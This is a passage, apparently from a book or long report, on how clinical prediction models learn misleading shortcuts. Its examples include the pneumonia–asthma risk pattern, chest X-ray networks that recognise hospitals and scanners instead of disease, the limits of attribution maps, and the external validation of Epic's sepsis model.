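*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that wrote the rules. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The two papers from the 1990s list asthma as an input but do not print this rule. The account of it therefore comes from Rich Caruana, a member of the original team, two decades later, although the 2015 paper found the same pattern again in the 14,199 records.

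Caruana and colleagues explain the pattern as follows:

1. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.
2. The care was so effective that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.
3. The models received each patient's asthma history and outcome, but not the treatment in between.
4. They learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

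The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care. In a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana said a model with this pattern was good for health insurers but needed repair before hospitals used it for admissions. An insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, but a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would remove the treatment that made the risk low.

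Some invented figures show the size of the possible error. If a share q of asthma patients receive intensive care, then

risk under current care = q × (risk with intensive care) + (1 − q) × (risk without it)

If 90% of asthma patients receive intensive care (q = 0.9), and their risk is 5% with it and 25% without it, their recorded risk is 7%, well below the 11% average. A hospital that stopped sending these patients to intensive care would raise their risk to 25%, so using the model would change the relationship it had learned. External validation at another hospital would not reveal this beforehand if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care, and the original data already covered 78 hospitals.

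Intensive care may not explain the whole pattern. Caruana and colleagues do not report how many asthma patients received it, and according to the 2017 talk, people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Among the patients with severe sepsis in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021), those with stable asthma had lower odds of dying in intensive care than those without asthma (odds ratio 0.57). Quicker admission does not easily explain this difference, because all of these patients were already in intensive care. Patients having an acute asthma attack had about four times the odds of death of those without asthma, so a yes-or-no asthma input can combine people with very different risks.

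*Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* also found fewer hospital deaths among women who had asthma as well as COPD, and suggests that they may have arrived with milder pneumonia. If so, part of the asthma patients' low risk would remain even if they were treated at home. The records from the 1990s are not enough to determine how much, which is sufficient reason not to base admissions on the low risk rating.

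### Why the team rejected the neural network

The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern, because it was trained on the same data. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried more about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

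The team therefore continued only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it. On the larger dataset, this choice lowered AUROC by about 0.02, a small loss in exchange for being able to inspect the whole model.

### Reading and editing the curves

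Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the larger dataset with a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. If p is the predicted probability of death, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. Logistic regression without interactions is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no heat maps. The training procedure fits the single curves first and then selects pairs that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

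To make a prediction, the model adds the height of each curve at the patient's value to the baseline. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient has both and the other terms cancel out, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk.

An expert can edit a curve without retraining the model. The asthma term was negative, so the expert could set it to zero or redraw it above zero. The researchers centre every curve to average zero across the training patients, so removing one does not shift the average score. However, setting the asthma term to zero would treat asthma as harmless. An expert who thinks it dangerous has to choose a positive value from medical knowledge, because the correct value cannot be determined from the data.

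The model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. The last two methods combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The model also revealed other odd patterns:

| Pattern in the pneumonia model | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk | Earlier or more aggressive care, as with asthma |
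| Risk is lower when there is no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function | Doctors did not order the test for patients who looked well |
| Risk jumps at about 67 | Retirement, with changes in activity and insurance |
| Risk jumps again at about 86 | Different treatment of the very old, or an error in the model |
| Risk falls above 100 | Too few patients to estimate it |

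The heart-rate curve revealed a problem in the data. The database listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients because it used zero for both normal and missing values. It contained no rates between 40 and 120, so the curve across that range was not based on any measurements.

### What a reader can miss

The asthma problem was easy to detect because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the pattern was large enough to reverse the expected effect. If intensive care had reduced the risk to 9% instead of 5% in the invented example, the overall risk for asthma patients would have been 10.6%, almost the same as the average. The asthma term would then have been close to zero and would probably have gone unnoticed, but sending these patients home would have been just as dangerous.

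A reader may also find a plausible explanation for a misleading pattern. In the Spanish study, patients with type 2 diabetes died less often in hospital, and the researchers mention the "obesity paradox", the finding that obese patients sometimes have better survival. A doctor seeing this pattern in a model might accept that explanation or suspect a difference in treatment, and the curve would look the same in both cases.

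A model's size can also make it hard to inspect. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model to predict hospital readmission from 3,956 inputs. It nearly matched boosted trees in accuracy (0.783 against 0.784) but had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers suggest sorting terms by importance, which helps reviewers find patterns that affect many patients, but a term that endangers a small group could still be too far down the list for anyone to read.

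Removing a suspect input before training can make matters worse. Another of the 46 inputs counted how many of ten conditions, including asthma, a patient had. A model retrained without the asthma input could still pick up some of the pattern from that count, or from wheezing and chronic lung disease. Caruana therefore advises keeping suspect inputs during training and editing their terms afterwards, when an expert can see them.

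Editing the model may remove only part of an effect. If two inputs are identical and their combined weight should be 10, weights of 10 and 0 predict as well as 5 and 5. Deleting the first input removes the whole effect in the first case and half of it in the second. An effect can also move between the curve for one input and the term for a pair of inputs, so someone who flattens the asthma curve needs to check every pair that includes asthma.

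A hospital with treatment records could also check the model directly by counting how many of the patients it rates as low risk received intensive care, separately for groups such as those with asthma. A high count would mean that the low risk might depend on treatment, even if the curve were flat. The check would also work for a neural network.

### The case for requiring readable models

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) summarises the case made by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others for preferring readable models in high-stakes decisions unless there is a compelling reason not to. Critics reply that less accurate models could lead to worse outcomes. The loss in accuracy varies. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the Explainable Boosting Machine, Microsoft's readable additive model, as comparable in accuracy to leading opaque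 models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a lower AUROC for an additive model (0.900) than for an opaque one (0.917).

The 2026 study argues that institutions can keep the more accurate model and explain it with separate software, losing little of what the readable model would have shown. Such software might well have revealed the asthma pattern, but it can also introduce mistakes of its own. During development, the researchers caught a coding error that reversed the direction of every explanation from LIME, a popular tool. In the pneumonia project, an error like that would have made asthma appear to raise the predicted risk, as doctors expected it to.

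As with the scanner rule, correcting the asthma pattern would probably lower the held-out score. An opaque model's lead of 0.017 might reflect useful medical detail or come partly from patterns an expert would remove.

Readable rules may work better for some cases than for others within one system. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested such rules for allocating donated kidneys. When two models both certified a decision, the rules were almost as accurate as XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method. Most of the loss in accuracy came from kidneys that only one model certified, and XGBoost was also less accurate on those. A hospital could use readable rules for the clear cases and leave the others to doctors.

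*Epistemic Compression* (2026) adds that simple models take less work to recalibrate when conditions change, though it acknowledges that researchers do not consistently publish comparisons of how simple and complex models handle such changes. Readable models also have practical drawbacks. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that matching an opaque model's accuracy with a readable one can take considerable subject expertise. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) warns that full explanations help attackers copy or exploit a model, which gives companies a reason to keep using opaque ones.

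For hospital records in tables, readable models often lose so little accuracy that a vendor should have to justify an opaque one. But a readable model helps little unless someone with the right knowledge reads it. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), on ground movement in earthquakes, edits only the curves for inputs whose physics is well understood. The approach is also of little use for images. Caruana says that additive models work less well than deep neural networks on pixels, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a doctor.

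### Predicting risk if care were withheld

A readable model can expose the asthma problem, but estimating how many asthma patients would die at home requires a different kind of prediction. Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and let x be the facts known on arrival. The pneumonia models estimated E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among similar patients under the care they received. Deciding whether to admit a patient requires E[Y^(home) | X = x], the average outcome if all those patients stayed at home. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2021) uses this notation and sets out two conditions for estimating the second quantity from ordinary records.

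One condition is overlap, meaning that patients of each kind must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. The larger pneumonia dataset contained only hospital patients, so it had no outcomes for patients treated at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this in 1997 and assumed that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption could fail for groups like the asthma patients.

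The records must also include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, a condition called unconfoundedness. Suppose doctors sent home only the asthma patients who looked well, but did not record how they looked. The patients at home might then do better than those in hospital, even if each patient would have been safer in hospital.

The second dataset included patients treated at home, but this did not remove the problem. The neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 132 of those 394 had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues (2005) assumed that these 132 would have had the same outcomes at home. Their estimate that the model could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States depended on this assumption, and they described the result as preliminary.

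A held-out test cannot establish how accurately a model predicts outcomes under a particular treatment, because some patients in the test data received a different one. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, describe methods for estimating how accurate such predictions would have been if everyone had followed that treatment. But *Making predictions under interventions* (2024) notes that such predictions rely on assumptions that the observed data cannot verify.

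Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would make the two groups comparable. *From algorithms to action* (2024) cautions that single trials are usually too small to model many patient characteristics. For pneumonia, Cooper and colleagues also considered such a trial unethical, because it would send some severely ill patients home. They proposed randomly giving some clinicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving clinicians a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Such a trial measures how the tool affects doctors' actual decisions. The researchers would still need to check the results for asthma patients separately.

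## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

Researchers found the asthma pattern because the pneumonia models had a readable term for asthma. A neural network that classifies chest X-rays has no such term for the hospital or the scanner, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which patterns it uses.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel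 to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labelled positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They then measured AUROC on images that none of the networks had seen:

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
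|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The combined network seemed far better than the others on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's X-rays. A rule that ignored the images and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

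AUROC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a well one. In about three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled test, the ill patient was from Mount Sinai and the well one from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. The published scores imply that the combined network ranked at least 97% of those pairs correctly, compared with about 80% of pairs within Mount Sinai and about 73% within the NIH.

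The combined network also had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling the data may have made it a better detector. The pooled test still greatly overstated how well it would do at a new hospital. With the alert threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases, 28% of alerts were correct in the pooled test and 1.3% in Indiana. Most of that difference is due to the rarity of pneumonia in Indiana, but 1.3% is barely better than picking patients at random. Only 39 Indiana images were positive, so the AUROC of 0.815 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.745 to 0.885. That small number may also explain why the two single-hospital networks showed no clear fall in Indiana, although each did clearly worse at the other's hospital.

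Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left or right was one useful clue, but cropping it out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

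A network could even distinguish X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 portable X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers learned this only by looking through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model trained entirely on one hospital's X-rays can still learn to recognise the department instead of the disease.

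### Varying the disease rates

A separate network identified the hospitals, so its success shows that the hospital was a usable clue, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. The third column below, calculated from the pneumonia rates at each hospital, gives the score of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

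| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone, pooled | Network, pooled | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks scored higher on the pooled test and lower in Indiana when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia, whichever hospital had more of it. The improvement on the pooled test is well beyond chance, but the drop in Indiana is less certain because the margins of error for the five Indiana scores overlap. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the pooled and Indiana scores were almost the same.

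### COVID-19 models trained on two collections

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and many developers took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They used 408 positive X-rays from a public collection that volunteers had assembled from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the left-right marker, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

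The University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, called this "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 news article. Methods that weaken a partial link between the source and the disease do not work here, because the data contain no exceptions to learn from.

DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance, presumably measured relative to chance. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out Spanish images but poorly on the first dataset. The team had expected the Spanish data to be cleaner because its positive and negative images came from one region and one research group published them. However, the negatives came from a single hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a later period.

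The researchers also checked other explanations for the fall. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so excessive complexity did not cause it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled as infected may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

To find out what the networks were using, the team made attribution maps, which score each pixel by its estimated influence on a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network redraws images and another tries to tell them from real ones, to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease,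 but also the markers and the image borders. The diagnostic networks usually gave the redrawn images the intended label, so the redrawing had changed features they used, but this does not show how much each change mattered.

The strongest evidence came from changing one detail at a time. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their previous value for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images,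 so they show that such details could sway the networks' predictions, but not how often the details determined a diagnosis.

It is unclear whether any patients were affected. According to the Allen School, several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the models built this way, but possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

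### When the outside hospital has the same shortcut

External validation exposed these models because many of the shortcuts did not carry over to the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that other shortcuts might carry over, since networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well in the outside dataset as in their own. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over.

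Suppose 60% of COVID-19 patients and 40% of other patients are men at both the original hospital and the outside one. A model that recognises only sex would have an AUROC of 0.60 at both hospitals, and the outside result would look like evidence of a weak but real ability to detect the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They infer this from the half of the performance that was lost in outside testing and the shortcuts that still worked there, and did not measure the share directly.

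Some shortcuts, like the tubes that drain a collapsed lung, exist wherever doctors treat the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Testing the two groups separately would reveal the gap, but someone first has to record which images contain a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) provides drain labels for part of a public collection. Non-experts made them, so a hospital might not need radiologists for this work.

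### Hiding the lungs

A network that can still diagnose pneumonia when the lungs are blacked out must be using something else. *Mask of truth* (2024) describes networks trained and tested on a Spanish hospital's X-rays with the lungs covered by a box. They reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93 for fluid around the lungs and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. This shows how much information lies outside the lungs, but these networks could only use that information. The more relevant test for a hospital is to hide the lungs from a model trained on complete images. In that test, performance on pneumonia fell but stayed better than chance until the mask covered the whole image.

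The test needs only the finished model and a way to outline the lungs. Its main weakness is that some of the information outside the lungs is medically relevant. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), covering everything except a tight area around the lungs lowered average AUROC from 0.783 to 0.777 in one network and from 0.794 to 0.786 in another. These small losses suggest that the masks removed some useful context. Blacking out part of an image also makes it unlike the training images, which may account for some of any fall in accuracy. Leaving only the lungs visible does not remove a shortcut such as image sharpness, which affects the lungs too.

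### Training a classifier to look for one cue

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a test for sharpness and contrast. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, split them at random into two groups and altered the sharpness of one group. No image showed disease, so a network trained to separate the groups could do so only by sharpness. They trained other networks to detect altered contrast in the same way.

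The researchers tested each of these "shortcut detectives" in two ways. First, they used COVID-19 data that they believed to be free of the shortcut, where a detective should not be able to tell positive from negative images. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. When they then added the shortcut to one class, the detectives separated the classes perfectly. The first test matters because disease can also change the contrast of an X-ray, and a detective that reacted to disease would raise false alarms. The test is valid only if the data are free of the shortcut, and the researchers had good reason to think they were, because Henry Ford Health had collected its positive and negative images at the same hospitals over the same months.

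When applied to COVIDx, the public dataset behind COVID-Net, the detectives separated positive from negative images with an AUROC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On three other COVID-19 datasets they scored between 0.45 and 0.56. The researchers then compared two diagnostic networks:

| Training data | Held-out test | Three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
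| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

A hospital that chose between them by held-out score would have bought the wrong one. Running the detectives could have exposed the risk before anyone trained a diagnostic model. But they test the dataset, so they cannot show which of its shortcuts a particular model uses, and each detects only the cue it was trained on. The contrast between COVIDx and the other datasets may have other causes, since COVIDx images could also differ in ways that nobody built a detective for.

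The contrast detective also distinguished real X-rays from AI-generated ones almost perfectly. Developers who use synthetic images to make up for a shortage of X-rays from ill patients could therefore introduce a new shortcut.

### Changing the cue and keeping the anatomy

The marker swap is a contrastive test. Of all these methods, it gives the most direct evidence that a model uses a particular cue, but someone has to suspect the cue before they can test for it.

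Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) present software that could help apply the test to many images in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. It finds text and markers on an X-ray and paints over them to match the surroundings. In testing, it removed all annotations from 88.5% of X-rays, and another 8.9% had none to remove. In about 0.5% of images it mistakenly painted over something inside the lungs, usually because of jewellery or metal on clothing. Someone should therefore check the edited images whose predictions change most.

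Selby and colleagues used software that removes text from X-rays to test networks that identify whether the beam entered from the front or the back. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, so it had been relying on the text. Networks trained without text were accurate with or without it. The same approach would work for a diagnostic model, but removing text does not remove differences in contrast and sharpness. Changing those without changing the signs of disease is much harder, because a faint shadow on the lung is a difference in contrast.

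### The same patient on two machines

If a model gives a patient different risk estimates from X-rays taken on two scanners, and the patient's condition has not changed, the scanner is the likely reason. Testers don't need to guess which cue the model uses, because switching scanners changes the contrast, sharpness, text and image processing together. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show which of them matters. It also misses shortcuts that stay with the patient, such as sex or a chest drain.

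Suitable pairs of images are scarce. Doctors seldom have a medical reason to X-ray someone on two machines within an hour, and each image adds radiation. Hospital records contain patients who moved from a portable scanner to a fixed one, but often they moved because they were getting better. A hospital could partly correct for recovery by using patients whose two scans came from the same machine over a similar period:

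scanner effect ≈ average change in predicted risk (machine changed) − average change in predicted risk (same machine)

If predicted risk fell by 12 percentage points in patients who changed machines and by 7 in those who did not, the change of machine might account for 5 of the 12 points. This would be an overestimate if the patients who changed machines were recovering faster.

The hospital also needs to know how staff took each image, and its files may not record this. Selby and colleagues found that the field describing a series of X-rays gave the direction of view in only 56.5% of cases. In 2.9% of those, relying on the field would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one.

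### Why attribution maps can mislead

Attribution maps appeal to hospitals because a doctor can see at a glance whether the highlighted area makes medical sense. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether these maps and two other kinds of explanation can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, including X-rays of hands and knees. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and compared these networks with ones in which the figure was below 10%.

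The maps could reveal a visible cue such as the tag when the researchers knew what it was and examined images that contained it. They were less useful for the blurred background. None of the methods could reliably separate the two kinds of network on images without the cue, which may be the only images a reviewer has. The maps also highlighted cues that a network did not rely on.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No type of explanation helped participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a named concept helped, and only for visible cues. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants, but they would have the same difficulty with blur.

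*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, in response, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and offers a way to compare types of explanation on this task. Even if a method's output contains a trace of the shortcut, a reviewer still has to notice it, and Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with people suggests that the difficulty of noticing is a large part of the problem.

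Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the maps reflect what a model has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on no images. The first group's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which shows that those networks had used it.

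All five mapping methods gave the watermark about twice the average importance under every condition, even in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in its importance, while its role in training, as a useful clue or a meaningless mark, explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps. Some methods gave the watermark less importance when the researchers reversed the numerical coding of light and dark, though the picture was the same.

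The markers on an X-ray are also bright and have sharp edges, so a map might highlight them whether or not the network uses them. Clark and colleagues did not test X-rays or the exact method that DeGrave and colleagues used, which extends one of the five. Still, Clark's results mean that the COVID-19 maps are weak evidence without the marker swaps, and that a map highlighting the lungs is equally weak reassurance.

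### A cue inside the model that the model may not use

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. Suppose a model represents each X-ray by two numbers, a for cloudiness in the lungs and b for the hospital, and calculates

risk score = 2a + 0b

A probe could identify the hospital perfectly from b even if changing b had no effect on the score. The hospital would then be a non-causal feature that the model had recorded but did not use as a shortcut. Showing that it is a shortcut requires changing the cue, or its link to the disease, and measuring how the predictions change.

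This distinction matters for foundation models, which developers train on large, varied datasets and then adapt to many tasks. Information that a model doesn't use for one task may become a shortcut when a hospital adapts the model to another. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* uses probes to look for real X-ray shortcuts in MedCLIP, a medical foundation model. It also describes earlier work in which signs of image-wide shortcuts appeared in a network's early layers, and signs of local ones, such as a red square, appeared in later layers. A probe applied to a single layer could therefore miss one of the two kinds.

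There is still too little evidence to say how often scanner or hospital marks affect the predictions of adapted foundation models. Phuntsho and colleagues list reliance on shortcuts among the failures they reviewed, and found no adaptation method consistently better than the others. Of 322 published studies that made controlled comparisons, only 97 included an externally validated version of the model.

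How much a model relies on a cue depends heavily on the task's data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) varied how closely a cue matched the diagnosis and found that reliance on the cue varied too. The best fixes combined rebalanced training data with a method that separates information about the cue from information about the disease inside the network.

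### Auditing a finished model for several shortcuts

A single cue can affect different patients through different parts of the image, and a map averaged across patients would blur these together. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, present an audit for finding such patterns without retraining the model. For chest X-rays, they first deliberately created a known problem by training models to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 images in which 90% of the patients with fluid were women and 90% of those without it were men. Accuracy differed by 37 to 41 percentage points between the best and worst of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis, depending on the type of network. The gap was only 10 to 12 points for networks trained on balanced data, even though sex was just as visible in those images.

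The audit compares attribution maps from three networks: the model under examination, a network that predicts sex, and a reference network trained on balanced data to detect fluid. It divides each image into regions and ranks them by importance in each map. Call the three rankings u, v and w. The score for one image is

shortcut alignment = correlation of (u − û) with (v − v̂)

where û and v̂ are the parts of u and v that can be predicted from w. A high score means that the examined model and the sex-predicting network emphasise the same regions for reasons the reference network does not share. Software then sorts the images into groups with similar patterns.

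The shortcut patterns on the chest X-rays centred on the breast shadow or lower areas outside the lungs, while the patterns linked to the diagnosis centred on the lungs. The groups also helped find mistakes. Across five datasets of X-rays, tissue slides, skin lesions and ordinary photographs, the researchers used error rates from half of the test images to pick the riskiest fifth of the other half. That fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors, so an auditor with time to examine only some of the images could start with it.

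Comparing three maps of the same image should cancel some of the effect Clark and colleagues found, because all three would highlight a bright object, though it may not cancel all of it. When Achara and colleagues masked the regions linked to the diagnosis, accuracy usually fell more than when they masked random regions. Masking the shortcut regions had weaker and less consistent effects on the gap between groups, and the researchers do not consider these masking tests conclusive.

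The audit can find several places where an attribute affects a model, but someone has to name the attribute first. At Mount Sinai, someone would have had to suspect the emergency department's scanners before anyone had noticed that their images were reversed. The hospital would also have needed enough labelled X-rays to train the two comparison networks.

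## The Epic sepsis model and the doctors' own suspicions

A network can identify which department a patient was in from an X-ray. Electronic medical records are more informative because they list the tests and drugs that doctors have ordered, and doctors order more of both for patients who worry them. Epic Systems, an American maker of medical record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a sepsis model that could use this information.

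Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors often miss them. A model that detected sepsis hours before the doctors did would therefore be valuable.

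### Adoption before independent testing

Epic built the first version of its model from the records of three health systems. The model is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. The model's 50 inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, past hospital stays and medication orders, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

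Epic released the model in 2018, though a health system in Colorado had licensed it the year before. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 8,206 stays at five of that system's hospitals. The team, which included an Epic employee, found an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used. But the Epic score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first measured the patient's lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. Doctors often order this test because they suspect sepsis. Part of the delay was because the model did not run in the emergency departments, where many patients had their first tests.

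Two years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger test, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, missing 1,709. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. In 660 of the 843 cases it caught, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves 183 patients whom an alert might have helped, or about one for every 38 stays flagged.

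Epic objected to the choice of threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company described 6 as a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and said attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

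The objection is partly valid against the complaint about false alarms, although the threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. It doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the 1,709 missed at 6.

The definition of sepsis accounts for more of the disagreement. No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to infer it from the records. Epic counted patients whose hospital billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team mainly used clinical criteria, such as signs of failing organs. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction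 tool less accurate than claimed*. Singh objected that Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

### How an order becomes a predictor

A blood culture tests for bacteria in the blood. Like the extra creatinine measurements in Google's kidney experiment, an order for one is a sign that a doctor is already worried.

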